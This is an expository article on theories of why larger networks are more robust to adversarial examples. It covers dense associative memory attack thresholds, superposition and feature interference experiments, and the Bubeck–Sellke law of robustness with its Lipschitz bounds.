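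The student's robustness depends on how many examples it has and how much each one reveals. The load $\alpha$ is the number of examples, scaled to the length of the patterns:

$$\alpha = \frac{M\,(p/2+1)!}{N^{p/2}}$$

For $p = 4$ this is $6M/N^2$, so with 1,024 entries a load of 1 means about 175,000 examples. The factor $\eta$ measures how strongly the hidden pattern shows in each example. For $p = 4$ it is

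$$\eta = \frac{2\beta_*^2}{(1-2\beta_*)^2}$$

where $\beta_*$ is the teacher's inverse temperature, which is higher when the examples are less noisy. At $\beta_* \approx 0.29$, the value in the simulations, $\eta$ is 1. At $\beta_* = 0.1$ it is only 1/32, and the student needs 32 times as many examples to be equally robust.

### The largest attack the student withstands

The attacker starts with the true pattern and replaces a fraction $e$ of its entries with the corresponding entries of one stored example. The student then adjusts the altered pattern until its energy stops falling. The result is either the true pattern or the example the attacker used.

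The altered pattern starts with an overlap of about $1-e$ with the true pattern, because the untouched entries all match it, while the replaced ones match only about half the time and so add nothing on average. By the same reasoning, its initial overlap with the attacker's example is about $e$.

Two forces now act on each entry. The slope of the energy gives their strength, which lowers the power from $p$ to $p-1$. The attacker's example pulls the entry towards its own value with strength $p\,e^{p-1}$. The stored examples together pull it towards the true pattern with strength $p\,\eta\alpha(1-e)^{p-1}$. Where the two disagree, the stronger force wins, so the student recovers the true pattern if

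$$e^{p-1} < \eta\alpha\,(1-e)^{p-1}$$

Taking the root of order $p-1$ on both sides gives $e < x(1-e)$, with $x = (\eta\alpha)^{1/(p-1)}$. The largest fraction that the attacker can replace without succeeding is therefore

$$e^* = \frac{x}{x+1}$$

For $p = 4$ and $\eta = 1$, $x$ is the cube root of the load:

| Load $\alpha$ | Stored examples if $N = 1{,}024$ | $x$ | Threshold $e^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
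| 1 | 175,000 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.4 million | 2 | 0.67 |
| 27 | 4.7 million | 3 | 0.75 |
| 729 | 127 million | 9 | 0.90 |

Adding examples has quickly diminishing returns. Multiplying their number by 27 raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.75, and another factor of 27 raises it only to 0.90. Once the load is large, halving the threshold's distance from 1 takes about 8 times as many examples, or about 32 times if $p = 6$.

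In this model too, an altered input reaches all the copies at once, which was the main objection to redundancy. The examples still protect the student because the attack weakens their combined pull towards the true pattern without reversing it. When the attacker replaces half of the entries, that pull falls to an eighth of its original strength, but at a load of 27 it is still 27 times as strong as the pull of the attacker's example.

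These attacks are also large. About half of the replaced entries keep the same value, so at a threshold of 0.50 the attacker can change about a quarter of the pattern before the student fails. Replacing 5% of the entries would succeed only if $\eta\alpha$ were below about 1/7,000. At the loads in the table, the student therefore withstands much larger changes than an image classifier that fails after a barely visible one.

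The student has to start near the true pattern. For dense networks in this regime, researchers conjecture that no algorithm could find the pattern from a random start in a practical amount of time. The formula therefore describes how well a nearly correct pattern survives an attack, not how the student would find it.

### Simulations, and why random noise does less harm

Thériault and Tantari checked the formula by simulating students with $p = 4$ and averaging the results over 100 student patterns. The simulations agreed well with the formula when the attacker used a typical example. The formula was still a decent approximation when the attacker used the example that overlapped most with the true pattern, even though that choice is less consistent with the assumption that the two are unrelated. Among 175,000 examples, the closest should match the true pattern in about 60% of its entries.

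Random noise of the same size is much less effective because it doesn't pull the student towards any particular example. Replacing half of the entries with random values changes as many entries as the attack does and reduces the overlap with the true pattern just as much. With 1,024 entries, the random values typically have an overlap of about 1/32 with a given example, and cubing this gives a pull of about 1/33,000. The attacker's example has a pull of 1/8, roughly 4,000 times as strong. This ratio grows as the patterns get longer.

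Extra examples also protect against noise in the examples. If the number of examples grows as $N^3$, a student with $p = 4$ can recover the hidden pattern even when the teacher's temperature, which sets the noise, grows as $\sqrt{N}$. An ordinary Hopfield student needs only about $N$ examples, but it tolerates much less noise. Thériault and Tantari attribute the difference to redundancy and compare their result with an earlier one by Agliari and colleagues, who found the same tolerance in a network that stored far fewer memories than it could hold. Spare capacity and extra examples can give similar protection from random noise, at least in these networks.

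### Does the model explain why larger networks are more robust?

The model shows that a network can become more robust to a deliberate attack by storing more patterns. It is much less certain whether the same mechanism operates in large trained networks, partly because size means something different there. Each new example gives the student both more data and more weights. An engineer can enlarge an ordinary network without adding data, which has no equivalent in the model. Lengthening the patterns also enlarges the student, but makes it less robust if the number of examples stays the same. Going from 1,024 entries to 2,048 reduces a load of 27 to 6.75 and the threshold from 0.75 to 0.65.

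More stored patterns help the student only because they all come from one hidden pattern. Gaikwad (2026), in *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, considers the more usual case in which the stored patterns are separate memories, and an attacker corrupts some entries each time the network goes through them. If the memories are sufficiently distinct, a network with $p = 4$ is guaranteed to recover the right one as long as the attacker corrupts less than this share of the entries per pass:

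$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{4} - \frac{6M}{N^3}\right)$$

The guaranteed tolerance is close to 12.5% with few memories and falls to zero at $N^3/24$ memories, or about 45 million for patterns of 1,024 entries. Gaikwad notes that the bound is conservative, so the true tolerance may be higher. Still, the guarantee shrinks with every added memory, because the other memories interfere with the one the network is recovering. A trained network has to store information about many classes, so it probably has some of both effects.

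Because there is only one hidden pattern, the attacker also has no wrong class to aim at. A successful attack leaves the student with a noisy example, rather than making it mistake one meaningful thing for another as an attack on a classifier does. Thériault and Tantari acknowledge that describing misclassification more completely would require at least two hidden patterns.

The doctoral thesis *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (Thériault, 2026) studies several hidden patterns in a related model, the restricted Boltzmann machine. If the patterns are unrelated, a machine with several hidden units learns them as well as separate machines with one unit each. This makes it more plausible that results for one pattern carry over to several. If the patterns are correlated, however, the machine learns them in stages, in increasing detail as its dataset grows.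 Real classes such as cats and dogs share many features, so they are closer to the correlated case. These results concern learning, and the thesis does not extend the attack formula to several patterns.

The explanation also depends on the attacker using one example while all the others support the right answer. If the attacker could draw on as many weights as the defender, adding more weights would not obviously favor the defender. Thériault and Tantari point out that gradient-based attacks on ordinary networks also work by finding features stored in the weights and adding them to the input. They leave open whether such attacks rely on only a few weights. If so, the model could help explain why size improves robustness. But PGD computes its gradient through the whole network, and nothing in the method limits it to a small set of weights. Thériault restates the formula, the simulations and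 the open question without testing them on trained networks.

### When retrieving an example is the right answer

The attack works because each stored example, taken alone, is a poor likeness of the hidden pattern. If the teacher's noise is low enough, the examples cluster closely around that pattern, so pushing the student towards one of them does no harm. Thériault and Tantari compare this low-noise case with the prototype regime of trained dense networks, in which each stored pattern resembles a complete, typical member of a class. They compare the noisy case with the feature regime, in which each stored pattern gives only partial information and the network has to combine many.

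Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield described the two regimes in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (2016). Their networks learn their stored patterns by ordinary training, and the interaction order determines the regime. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026), an overview of Hopfield networks, explains that several stored patterns together produce the answer at low orders, while the one with the largest overlap dominates at high orders.

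Krotov and Hopfield tested the effect on adversarial examples in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (2017). They trained four networks on handwritten digits, each with 2,000 stored patterns, using interaction orders of 2, 3, 20 and 30. All four misclassified between 1.4% and 1.8% of ordinary test images. For each network, they then altered 10,000 test images just enough to change its answer. At orders 2 and 3, the altered images looked like the original digit with a little speckled noise. At order 30, they looked like two digits merged into one, or like one digit with another faintly visible behind it. A person might hesitate over these images too, which means many of them are not strictly adversarial examples.

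The network of order 30 correctly classified 97% of the images that fooled the networks of order 2 and 3. This is a test of transfer, in which the attacker prepares images on one network and uses them on another. Such a test can make a network look more robust than it is. Images prepared against the order-30 network itself fooled it almost every time, as the procedure guaranteed. Krotov and Hopfield set no perturbation budget, so their results give no robust accuracy that can be compared with other classifiers'. A later paper, *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024), suggests further work on the link between interaction order and resistance to adversarial examples. The 2026 overview cautions that robustness in these memories does not imply robustness in other networks that use high powers.

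All four networks had the same number of stored patterns, so the experiment shows the effect of the interaction order and not of size. One could test Thériault and Tantari's formula by keeping the order low, training networks with different numbers of stored patterns on the same digits, and attacking each one directly within a fixed budget. Their later paper, *Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory* (2025), trains a related memory on real data and grows it during training, but its goals are more stable training, interpretable solutions and less computation.

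## Features that share dimensions, and whether width relieves the crowding

The argument from redundancy assumes that a network has more neurons than features, but in superposition a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. If this crowding makes a network easier to attack, a wider layer might help by giving the features more room, even if it holds no copies of them. Whether it helps depends on how many features the wider network represents.

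Many output layers are crowded, with more classes than dimensions. A classifier scores each class by comparing the activations of its last hidden layer with a direction belonging to that class. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the image classifier ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions in this layer but 1,000 ImageNet classes. The language model Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions and more than 128,000 possible tokens. By contrast, Doimo and colleagues found their clones in layers with many more neurons than classes.

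Nobody has a complete list of the features inside a network, so the evidence there is less direct. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that many neurons in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 respond to one recognizable thing, such as a curve. In large language models such neurons seem to be rare, and most respond to a mixture of unrelated things. Superposition would produce mixed neurons, but finding them does not prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, September 2026), a survey, describes small networks that develop mixed neurons even with room for every feature, because the random starting weights happen to place several features on the same neuron.

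### How one feature disturbs another

Suppose a layer represents feature $i$ by a direction $v_i$ of length 1, and the number $a_i$ measures how strongly the feature is present in the input. The layer's activations $h$ are the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by its strength. Later layers can read feature $j$ by measuring how far $h$ extends along $v_j$:

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

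The first term is the correct value. The sum is the interference from the other features, each of which contributes its strength times its overlap with feature $j$ (the cosine of the angle between their directions). If all the directions were at right angles, the overlaps would be zero and the reading would be exact.

Three features in two dimensions show why a network can tolerate some overlap. If their directions are 120 degrees apart, the overlap between any two is −0.5. When only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into 1, 0 and 0, matching the input exactly. But when all three features are present with strength 1, each reading is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the layer's activations are the same as when no feature is present.

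Crowding therefore does little harm as long as the features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any given input. A network can also subtract a small constant from each reading to remove weak false signals. Neither sparsity nor this subtraction protects reliably against an attacker, who can activate features in combinations that natural inputs almost never contain.

### Attacks on networks with a known amount of crowding

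Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. They controlled the crowding by varying sparsity, which is how often each feature was absent. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when features were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

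They then attacked these networks with input changes a tenth as long as the average input. Gradient search worked poorly because the ReLUs output zero about 99% of the time on very sparse inputs, so the experimenters calculated the best attacks from the weights. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. More data would not remove this weakness, because overlapping directions remain the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited training examples.

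Elhage and colleagues also tried adversarial training. This reduced superposition, but eliminating it entirely required attacks with a norm 80% of the input's. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since there are other explanations that do not involve it.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended these experiments using 100 features and 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks at different levels of sparsity and attacked them with a one-step gradient method, adding a little noise so that the gradient did not vanish. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension.

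In one clear exception, vulnerability dipped when the networks stored their features as pairs of opposite directions. A likely reason is that each feature then overlaps with only one other, and the interference is always negative, so the ReLU removes it whenever the feature is absent. Gorton and Lewis conclude that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, which makes the networks harder to compare. Adversarial training avoids this problem because the original data can stay the same. When Gorton and Lewis trained networks on equal parts clean and attacked inputs, the networks represented fewer features per dimension and became less vulnerable. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the average interference was about twice as large in the one trained without attacked inputs. Many of the adversarially trained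 networks were also more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict.

To study a realistic network, they used ResNet18 classifiers that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. They could not count the features directly, so they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of candidate features, called latents, using only a few at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of robust classifiers more accurately than those of less robust ones, as one would expect if the robust classifiers had fewer overlapping features.

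Gorton and Lewis could think of no other change that would lower the autoencoder's error, but the near-duplicate feature maps in adversarially trained networks might also lower it, because duplicates make activations easier to rebuild whether or not the features overlap. They also found that PGD attacks raised the average number of active latents in the classifier's last stage from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. The increase under PGD fits the idea that strong attacks work by activating many interfering features, although an autoencoder may also use more latents because an attacked image produces unfamiliar activations. They acknowledge that without a way to change superposition directly in a real network, they cannot say how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

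### Does adversarial training always reduce crowding?

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can increase the number of features instead. They too used sparse autoencoders, but counted effective features, a measure that gives less weight to latents the network seldom uses. If latent $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of all the latent activity, the number of effective features is

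$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

Four equally active latents count as four effective features. If one latent accounts for 70% of the activity and the other three for 10% each, they count as about 2.6. Dividing the number of effective features, $F$, by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. In small networks with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true value.

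Bereska and colleagues found that the effect of adversarial training depended on how hard the task was for the network. On simple tasks with plenty of capacity, training made the networks more robust and increased the number of effective features they represented. That number fell when the task was complex or capacity was limited. Both patterns appeared across fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNet-18, on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10.

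These results undermine the simple rule that a network has to lose features to become robust. They also suggest that a network may fill spare capacity with more features instead of using it to keep existing ones further apart. They do not flatly contradict the results of Gorton and Lewis, because a layer's activations can become easier to reconstruct even as activity spreads more evenly over the latents, and neither measurement captures the overlaps between features directly.

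Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced superposition. Dropout may lead a network to store the same information in several neurons, and these copies would take up capacity that other features could use.

### Attacks that follow the overlaps

If attackers exploit interference, the overlaps should predict which changes they make. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with networks that add up the evidence for each class and choose the class with the largest total. A narrow middle layer forces the classes to share dimensions. The correct answer is easy to recalculate after any change to the input, so it is clear whether an attack has altered it.

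Let $w_s$ be the direction of the correct class and $w_t$ that of the class the attacker wants. If input $i$ moves the narrow layer's activations along $v_i$, the most effective attack of a given length changes that input by an amount proportional to

$$v_i \cdot (w_t - w_s)$$

The attacker can therefore benefit from changing the evidence for a third class. Suppose $w_s$ points east and $w_t$ points north. If the third class points northeast, the formula gives zero, and the attacker does not change its evidence. If it points southeast, directly opposite to $w_t - w_s$, reducing its evidence pushes the network strongly towards the wrong answer. Both networks have three classes in two dimensions, but they are vulnerable to different attacks.

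The attacks PGD found closely matched the changes the formula predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about zero for random changes. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network placed the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempts produced an adversarial example.

With more classes per dimension, the networks' robust accuracy fell sharply:

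| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The figures for one class per dimension probably fall short of 100% because of ordinary mistakes and inputs whose correct class changed under attack. The table also shows how much width can help when the number of classes hardly changes. Robust accuracy was 11.1% with 8 classes in 2 dimensions and 87.2% with 10 classes in 5 dimensions.

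Interference may also explain why an attack prepared on one network often fools another. Networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently when the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. Strong correlations in the data made every network arrange the classes in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. Protection by copies requires the copies to react differently to the same change, but networks that learn from the same correlated data may react alike even if they share no weights.

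### The same test in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues next inserted a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers and MLPs. For each successful attack, they measured how the altered pixels changed the score of every class except the correct one and the one the network chose instead. They then compared these changes with those expected from the overlaps between class directions.

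On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. The trend also appeared in a ResNet-50 whose clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 94.5% and 97.2%, so a loss of clean accuracy in the narrower networks does not explain it.

The overlaps therefore help to predict what an attack looks like, but reducing them did little to stop attacks from succeeding. Stevinson and colleagues attacked the vision transformers with a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one for CIFAR-10:

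| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Increasing the number of dimensions from 2 to 10 reduced the average overlap between class directions from about 0.61 to 0.12. Robust accuracy rose by about two percentage points, far less than clean accuracy did, so the attack success rate increased from about 80% to 85%.

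Stevinson and colleagues take the low, nearly constant robust accuracy as evidence that the vulnerability is not just a result of reduced capacity. The same result also counts against crowding in the last layer as the main cause, because relieving that crowding should then have made the networks more robust. Features in earlier layers may still interfere, or the attacks may exploit something else. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary. An attacker uses whichever weakness requires the smallest change, so if one is removed, the attacker may still be able to use another.

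### What doubling the width would do

A rough calculation with idealized features can show when extra width should reduce interference. Suppose a layer has $m$ dimensions and represents $n$ features by random directions of length 1. The overlap between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so with 1,000 dimensions it is about 0.032.

An attacker wants to raise the reading of one feature and can change the strengths of all the others, as long as the squares of the changes add up to no more than 1. The best strategy is to change each feature in proportion to its overlap with the target, which shifts the reading by

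$$\sqrt{\sum_{i \neq j} (v_j \cdot v_i)^2} \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}$$

With 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, the shift is about 3.2. Applying a perturbation of the same size to the target feature alone would shift the reading by only 1. Each of the other features changes by about 0.01 and contributes about 0.0003 to the shift, but the 10,000 contributions all have the same sign. If the signs were random, the total shift would be about 0.03, a hundred times smaller.

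The last column below gives the typical interference on an ordinary input, supposing that ten other features are present with strength 1:

| Features $n$ | Dimensions $m$ | Typical overlap | Largest shift from an attack | Typical interference on an ordinary input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 3.2 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.022 | 2.2 | 0.07 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 0.022 | 3.2 | 0.07 |

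Doubling the width without adding features reduces the attacker's shift by about 30%. If the number of features doubles too, the shift stays the same. Extra width therefore helps against this attack only if the number of features grows more slowly than the number of dimensions.

On ordinary inputs, interference between features depends on how many are present at once, so it falls as the layer gets wider, even if the layer stores twice as many features in total. A larger model could therefore become more accurate on ordinary inputs without becoming any harder to attack.

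A cleverer arrangement of the features would not change the picture much. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit for the total squared overlap of any $n$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, added up over every feature and all the others:

$$\frac{n(n-m)}{m}$$

Dividing by $n$ and taking the square root gives a typical shift of at least 3.0 for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, only slightly less than the 3.2 for random directions. The formula also fits the experiments of Elhage and colleagues. Measured by squared error, the attacker's advantage is about $n/m$, the number of features per dimension, and their networks' vulnerability followed this ratio.

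The calculation leaves out the limits on a real attacker, who changes pixels or words and cannot set every feature independently. It also leaves out ReLUs and thresholds, which remove some of the interference. In Stevinson and colleagues' small networks, those with 5 dimensions were more robust than those with 2 at the same number of classes per dimension, as long as there were at least two classes per dimension. Width can therefore bring some benefit even when that ratio stays the same.

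### Do larger models have more features?

The overlaps between features in a language model's output layer shrink as the model gets wider. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, treated each token as a feature in four families of models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width, as it would for random directions. The part of the models' loss that depends on size fell approximately as $1/m^{0.91}$, close to the $1/m$ that their simplified model predicts for strongly crowded features.

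The output layer is a favorable case for width, because vocabulary size usually changes little as the models in a family grow. With $n = 50{,}000$ tokens, the ratio $\sqrt{n/m}$ would fall from 7.1 at a width of $m = 1{,}000$ to 3.5 at $m = 4{,}000$. But an attacker can also exploit earlier layers, where features are more abstract and may be more numerous in larger models. Shi and colleagues caution that Liu and colleagues did not measure those intermediate layers, and that a good fit between the two exponents does not establish that interference causes the loss to fall.

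Training may also favor crowding. When Liu and colleagues compared simplified models of the same width, those with more superposition had lower loss. They suggest encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. They did not test robustness, but if interference helps attackers, models made more efficient this way could also be more vulnerable.

Evidence on the number of features inside larger models comes mainly from sparse autoencoders. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained them on several models of increasing size, including GPT-4, that shared an architecture and training setup. With 32 latents active at a time, larger models needed autoencoders with more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the autoencoder grew.

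This suggests that larger models have more features, but not necessarily more features per dimension. A larger model may need more latents because its activations have more dimensions to reconstruct, or because more than 32 of its features are present at once. Autoencoders can also split one feature into several latents. Even the largest autoencoder Gao and colleagues trained, with 16 million latents, missed a good deal. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructed ones, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

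Stevinson and colleagues expect the number of features to grow with capacity, because text from the internet contains a long tail of rare but useful concepts. Bereska and colleagues' finding that networks with spare capacity can add features under adversarial training is consistent with this. In principle, the number of features could grow faster than the width. Shi and colleagues review a theorem that limits the number of features a network can compute to roughly the square of its width, divided by a logarithm. The theorem applies to networks of fixed depth and numerical precision on certain families of logical tasks. If real models came close to that limit, doubling the width would nearly double the number of features per dimension, and the attacker's shift in the calculation above would grow by up to 40%. The autoencoder results do not show whether features grow faster than width, because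 they do not compare the two growth rates.

### Width that a layer does not use

The $m$ in these formulas counts the dimensions a network uses, which can be far fewer than its neurons. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with 384-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, without inserting a narrow layer. They measured the representation's effective dimension as the number of independent directions needed to account for 95% of the variation in its activations. It was 29 with the weakest weight decay they tried and 6 with the strongest.

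As the effective dimension fell, the side effects of attacks followed the overlaps between class directions more closely. The correlation was 0.14 at 29 effective dimensions, 0.27 at 12, 0.68 at 9 and 0.79 at 6. The sharpest rise came between 12 and 9 dimensions, around the point where the ten classes of CIFAR-10 would begin to have to share dimensions. The pattern of interference returned, but the experimenters did not report the robust accuracy of these networks, so it is unclear how much easier they were to fool.

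In Liu and colleagues' simplified model, by contrast, weight decay reduced superposition. The two results are compatible if weight decay limits how much a network represents. The simplified model can then drop its rarest features, which leaves more room for the rest. A classifier cannot drop a class without losing accuracy, so it has to fit the same number of classes into fewer dimensions.

Weight decay was also one of the conditions for clones to form, so a layer can be redundant and crowded at the same time. It may have hundreds of neurons that repeat the same few dimensions, while the features' directions overlap within those dimensions. Adding more such neurons averages out more random error but doesn't add dimensions for the features to use.

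## Why fitting data smoothly takes many parameters

A larger network could also resist attacks because fitting noisy data with a function that changes only slowly takes many parameters. If a small network fits such data, its output has to change steeply somewhere, and an attacker may be able to exploit the steep places. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a theorem, known as the law of robustness, that covers almost every type of model. Under its assumptions, a smooth fit takes about $d$ times as many parameters as a fit that doesn't have to be smooth, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions.

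### Smoothness and the smallest successful attack

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the greatest change in its output per unit of change in its input:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \sup_{x \neq x'} \frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

The double bars mean ordinary (Euclidean) length, and "sup" is the largest value the fraction can reach or approach. If the constant is small, the function is smooth in the sense that nearby inputs always get similar outputs.

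Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by computing a score $g(x)$ and checking whether it is positive or negative. The size of the score, $|g(x)|$, is the margin. If the score has Lipschitz constant $L$, an input change of length $r$ moves it by at most $Lr$. An attacker has to bring the score to zero, which takes a change of length

$$r \geq \frac{|g(x)|}{L}$$

With a margin of 0.6 and a Lipschitz constant of 3, no change shorter than 0.2 can alter the answer.

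Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the Lipschitz constant by ten without changing any of the network's answers. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the margin by the Lipschitz constant instead of using the constant alone. The law of robustness doesn't need this division because it requires the network's outputs to match labels between −1 and 1, which fixes their scale.

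A small Lipschitz constant guarantees robustness, but a network with a large one may still be robust, because the constant depends on the steepest place anywhere, which may be far from any real image. The constant also measures changes to the image by their Euclidean length, whereas attacks on images usually limit the change to each pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, and changing all of them by 8/255 produces a change of length 1.74. The Lipschitz constant therefore guarantees that a margin of 1 survives every such attack only if the constant is below about 0.57.

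### The law of robustness

The theorem concerns $n$ training examples, each with an input of $d$ numbers and a label between −1 and 1. The labels contain some noise, so even someone who knew the average label for every possible input would make a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$. This is the noise level. A model with a lower training error than that has fitted some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke proved that for nearly every random sample of data, all functions $f$ in a class with $p$ parameters satisfy

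$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f(x_i)-y_i)^2 \leq \sigma^2-\epsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is how far the training error lies below the noise level, and $\gtrsim$ omits constant and logarithmic factors. The result covers every function in the class, so it holds for any training method.

The table gives this lower limit for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of 3,072 values each. It counts every value as a separate dimension and sets the omitted factors and $\epsilon/\sigma$ to 1, so only the ratios between its entries are meaningful.

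| Parameters | Parameters per image | Lower limit on the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 | 55 |
| 500,000 | 10 | 18 |
| 5 million | 100 | 5.5 |
| 154 million | 3,072 | 1 |

Quadrupling the number of parameters halves the lower limit on the Lipschitz constant. Fitting the data at all takes roughly $n$ parameters, while fitting it with a Lipschitz constant near 1 takes roughly $nd$.

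A simple construction shows where the factor $d$ comes from. In high dimensions, random unit vectors are nearly all at least a distance of 1 apart. One can therefore fit the data by placing a smooth bump on each training input. The bump's height equals the input's label, and it falls to zero before reaching any other input. Each bump takes $d$ parameters for its position and one for its height, so $n$ bumps take $n(d+1)$ parameters.

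Projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions first makes it possible to fit the data with fewer parameters. Going from 1,000 dimensions to 10 cuts the parameters to a hundredth, but it also shrinks the distances about tenfold, so the bumps have to be ten times as steep. The formula gives the same factor, $\sqrt{1000/10} = 10$, so the limit cannot be improved, apart from the omitted factors.

### Why a smooth function rarely fits random labels

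The proof starts with a single function, chosen before anyone has seen the data. Suppose the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1. In many dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value at almost all inputs. Bubeck and Sellke assume a precise form of this, called isoperimetry:

$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f| \geq t\big) \leq 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$$

The left side is the probability that the function's value differs from its average by at least $t$, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the data.

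At least one of the labels +1 and −1 differs from the function's average output by 1 or more. With $d = 1{,}000$, $c = 1$ and a Lipschitz constant of 10, the function reaches the farther label on at most 1.3% of inputs. If 50 of 100 training examples have that label, the probability that the function fits them all is at most about $10^{-93}$.

Training searches through a class of functions. The chance that at least one of them fits is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). The class therefore needs about $10^{93}$ functions to have a reasonable chance of containing one that fits. If each parameter can take 1,000 values, $p$ parameters give $10^{3p}$ functions, so the class needs at least 31 parameters.

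Lowering the Lipschitz constant from 10 to 1 makes the function ten times as smooth. The chance for a single function then falls to about $10^{-10{,}842}$, and the class needs about 3,600 parameters, roughly a hundred times as many as before.

In general, the chance that one function fits is about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, so a class of $N$ functions is likely to contain one that fits only if $\ln N$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Since $\ln N$ is proportional to $p$ up to a logarithmic factor, $L$ has to be at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$. The full proof also covers approximate fits. If the training error is below the noise level, the function's outputs must correlate with the noise in the labels, which rarely happens by chance when the function is smooth.

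### What the theorem assumes

Isoperimetry holds for Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube. It also holds on some curved surfaces, where $d$ becomes the dimension of the surface instead of the number of pixels. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions, so photographs of cats and of ships could form separate groups. Researchers do not yet know whether real photographs come close to satisfying the condition.

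In *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, Peter (2026) proves the same lower limit for some models under a weaker condition than isoperimetry, one that allows values far from the average to be more common. The limit holds as long as the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithm, is at most about 61 times the number of examples. For larger models, Peter proves a weaker limit of order $n\sqrt{d}/p$, which in very high dimensions no longer rules out a smooth fit with about $n\sqrt{d}$ parameters.

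The weights also have to be bounded, because a single number with unlimited digits could encode any function, and the parameter count would then not limit what a network can fit. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that fits three quarters of up to $2^d/100$ random labels, with a Lipschitz constant far below the law's limit. This construction doesn't work on ordinary computers. A 32-bit parameter can take only about 4 billion values, so $\ln N$ is at most about $22p$ however large the weights are.

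The law may hold for two-layer networks without the restriction. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj first proposed it for these networks in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (2020), where they conjectured that a network with $m$ neurons that fits the data has a Lipschitz constant of at least about $\sqrt{n/m}$, whatever the size of its weights. This agrees with the general law because each neuron has about $d$ parameters. Shmalo proved the conjecture up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activation functions in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (2026).

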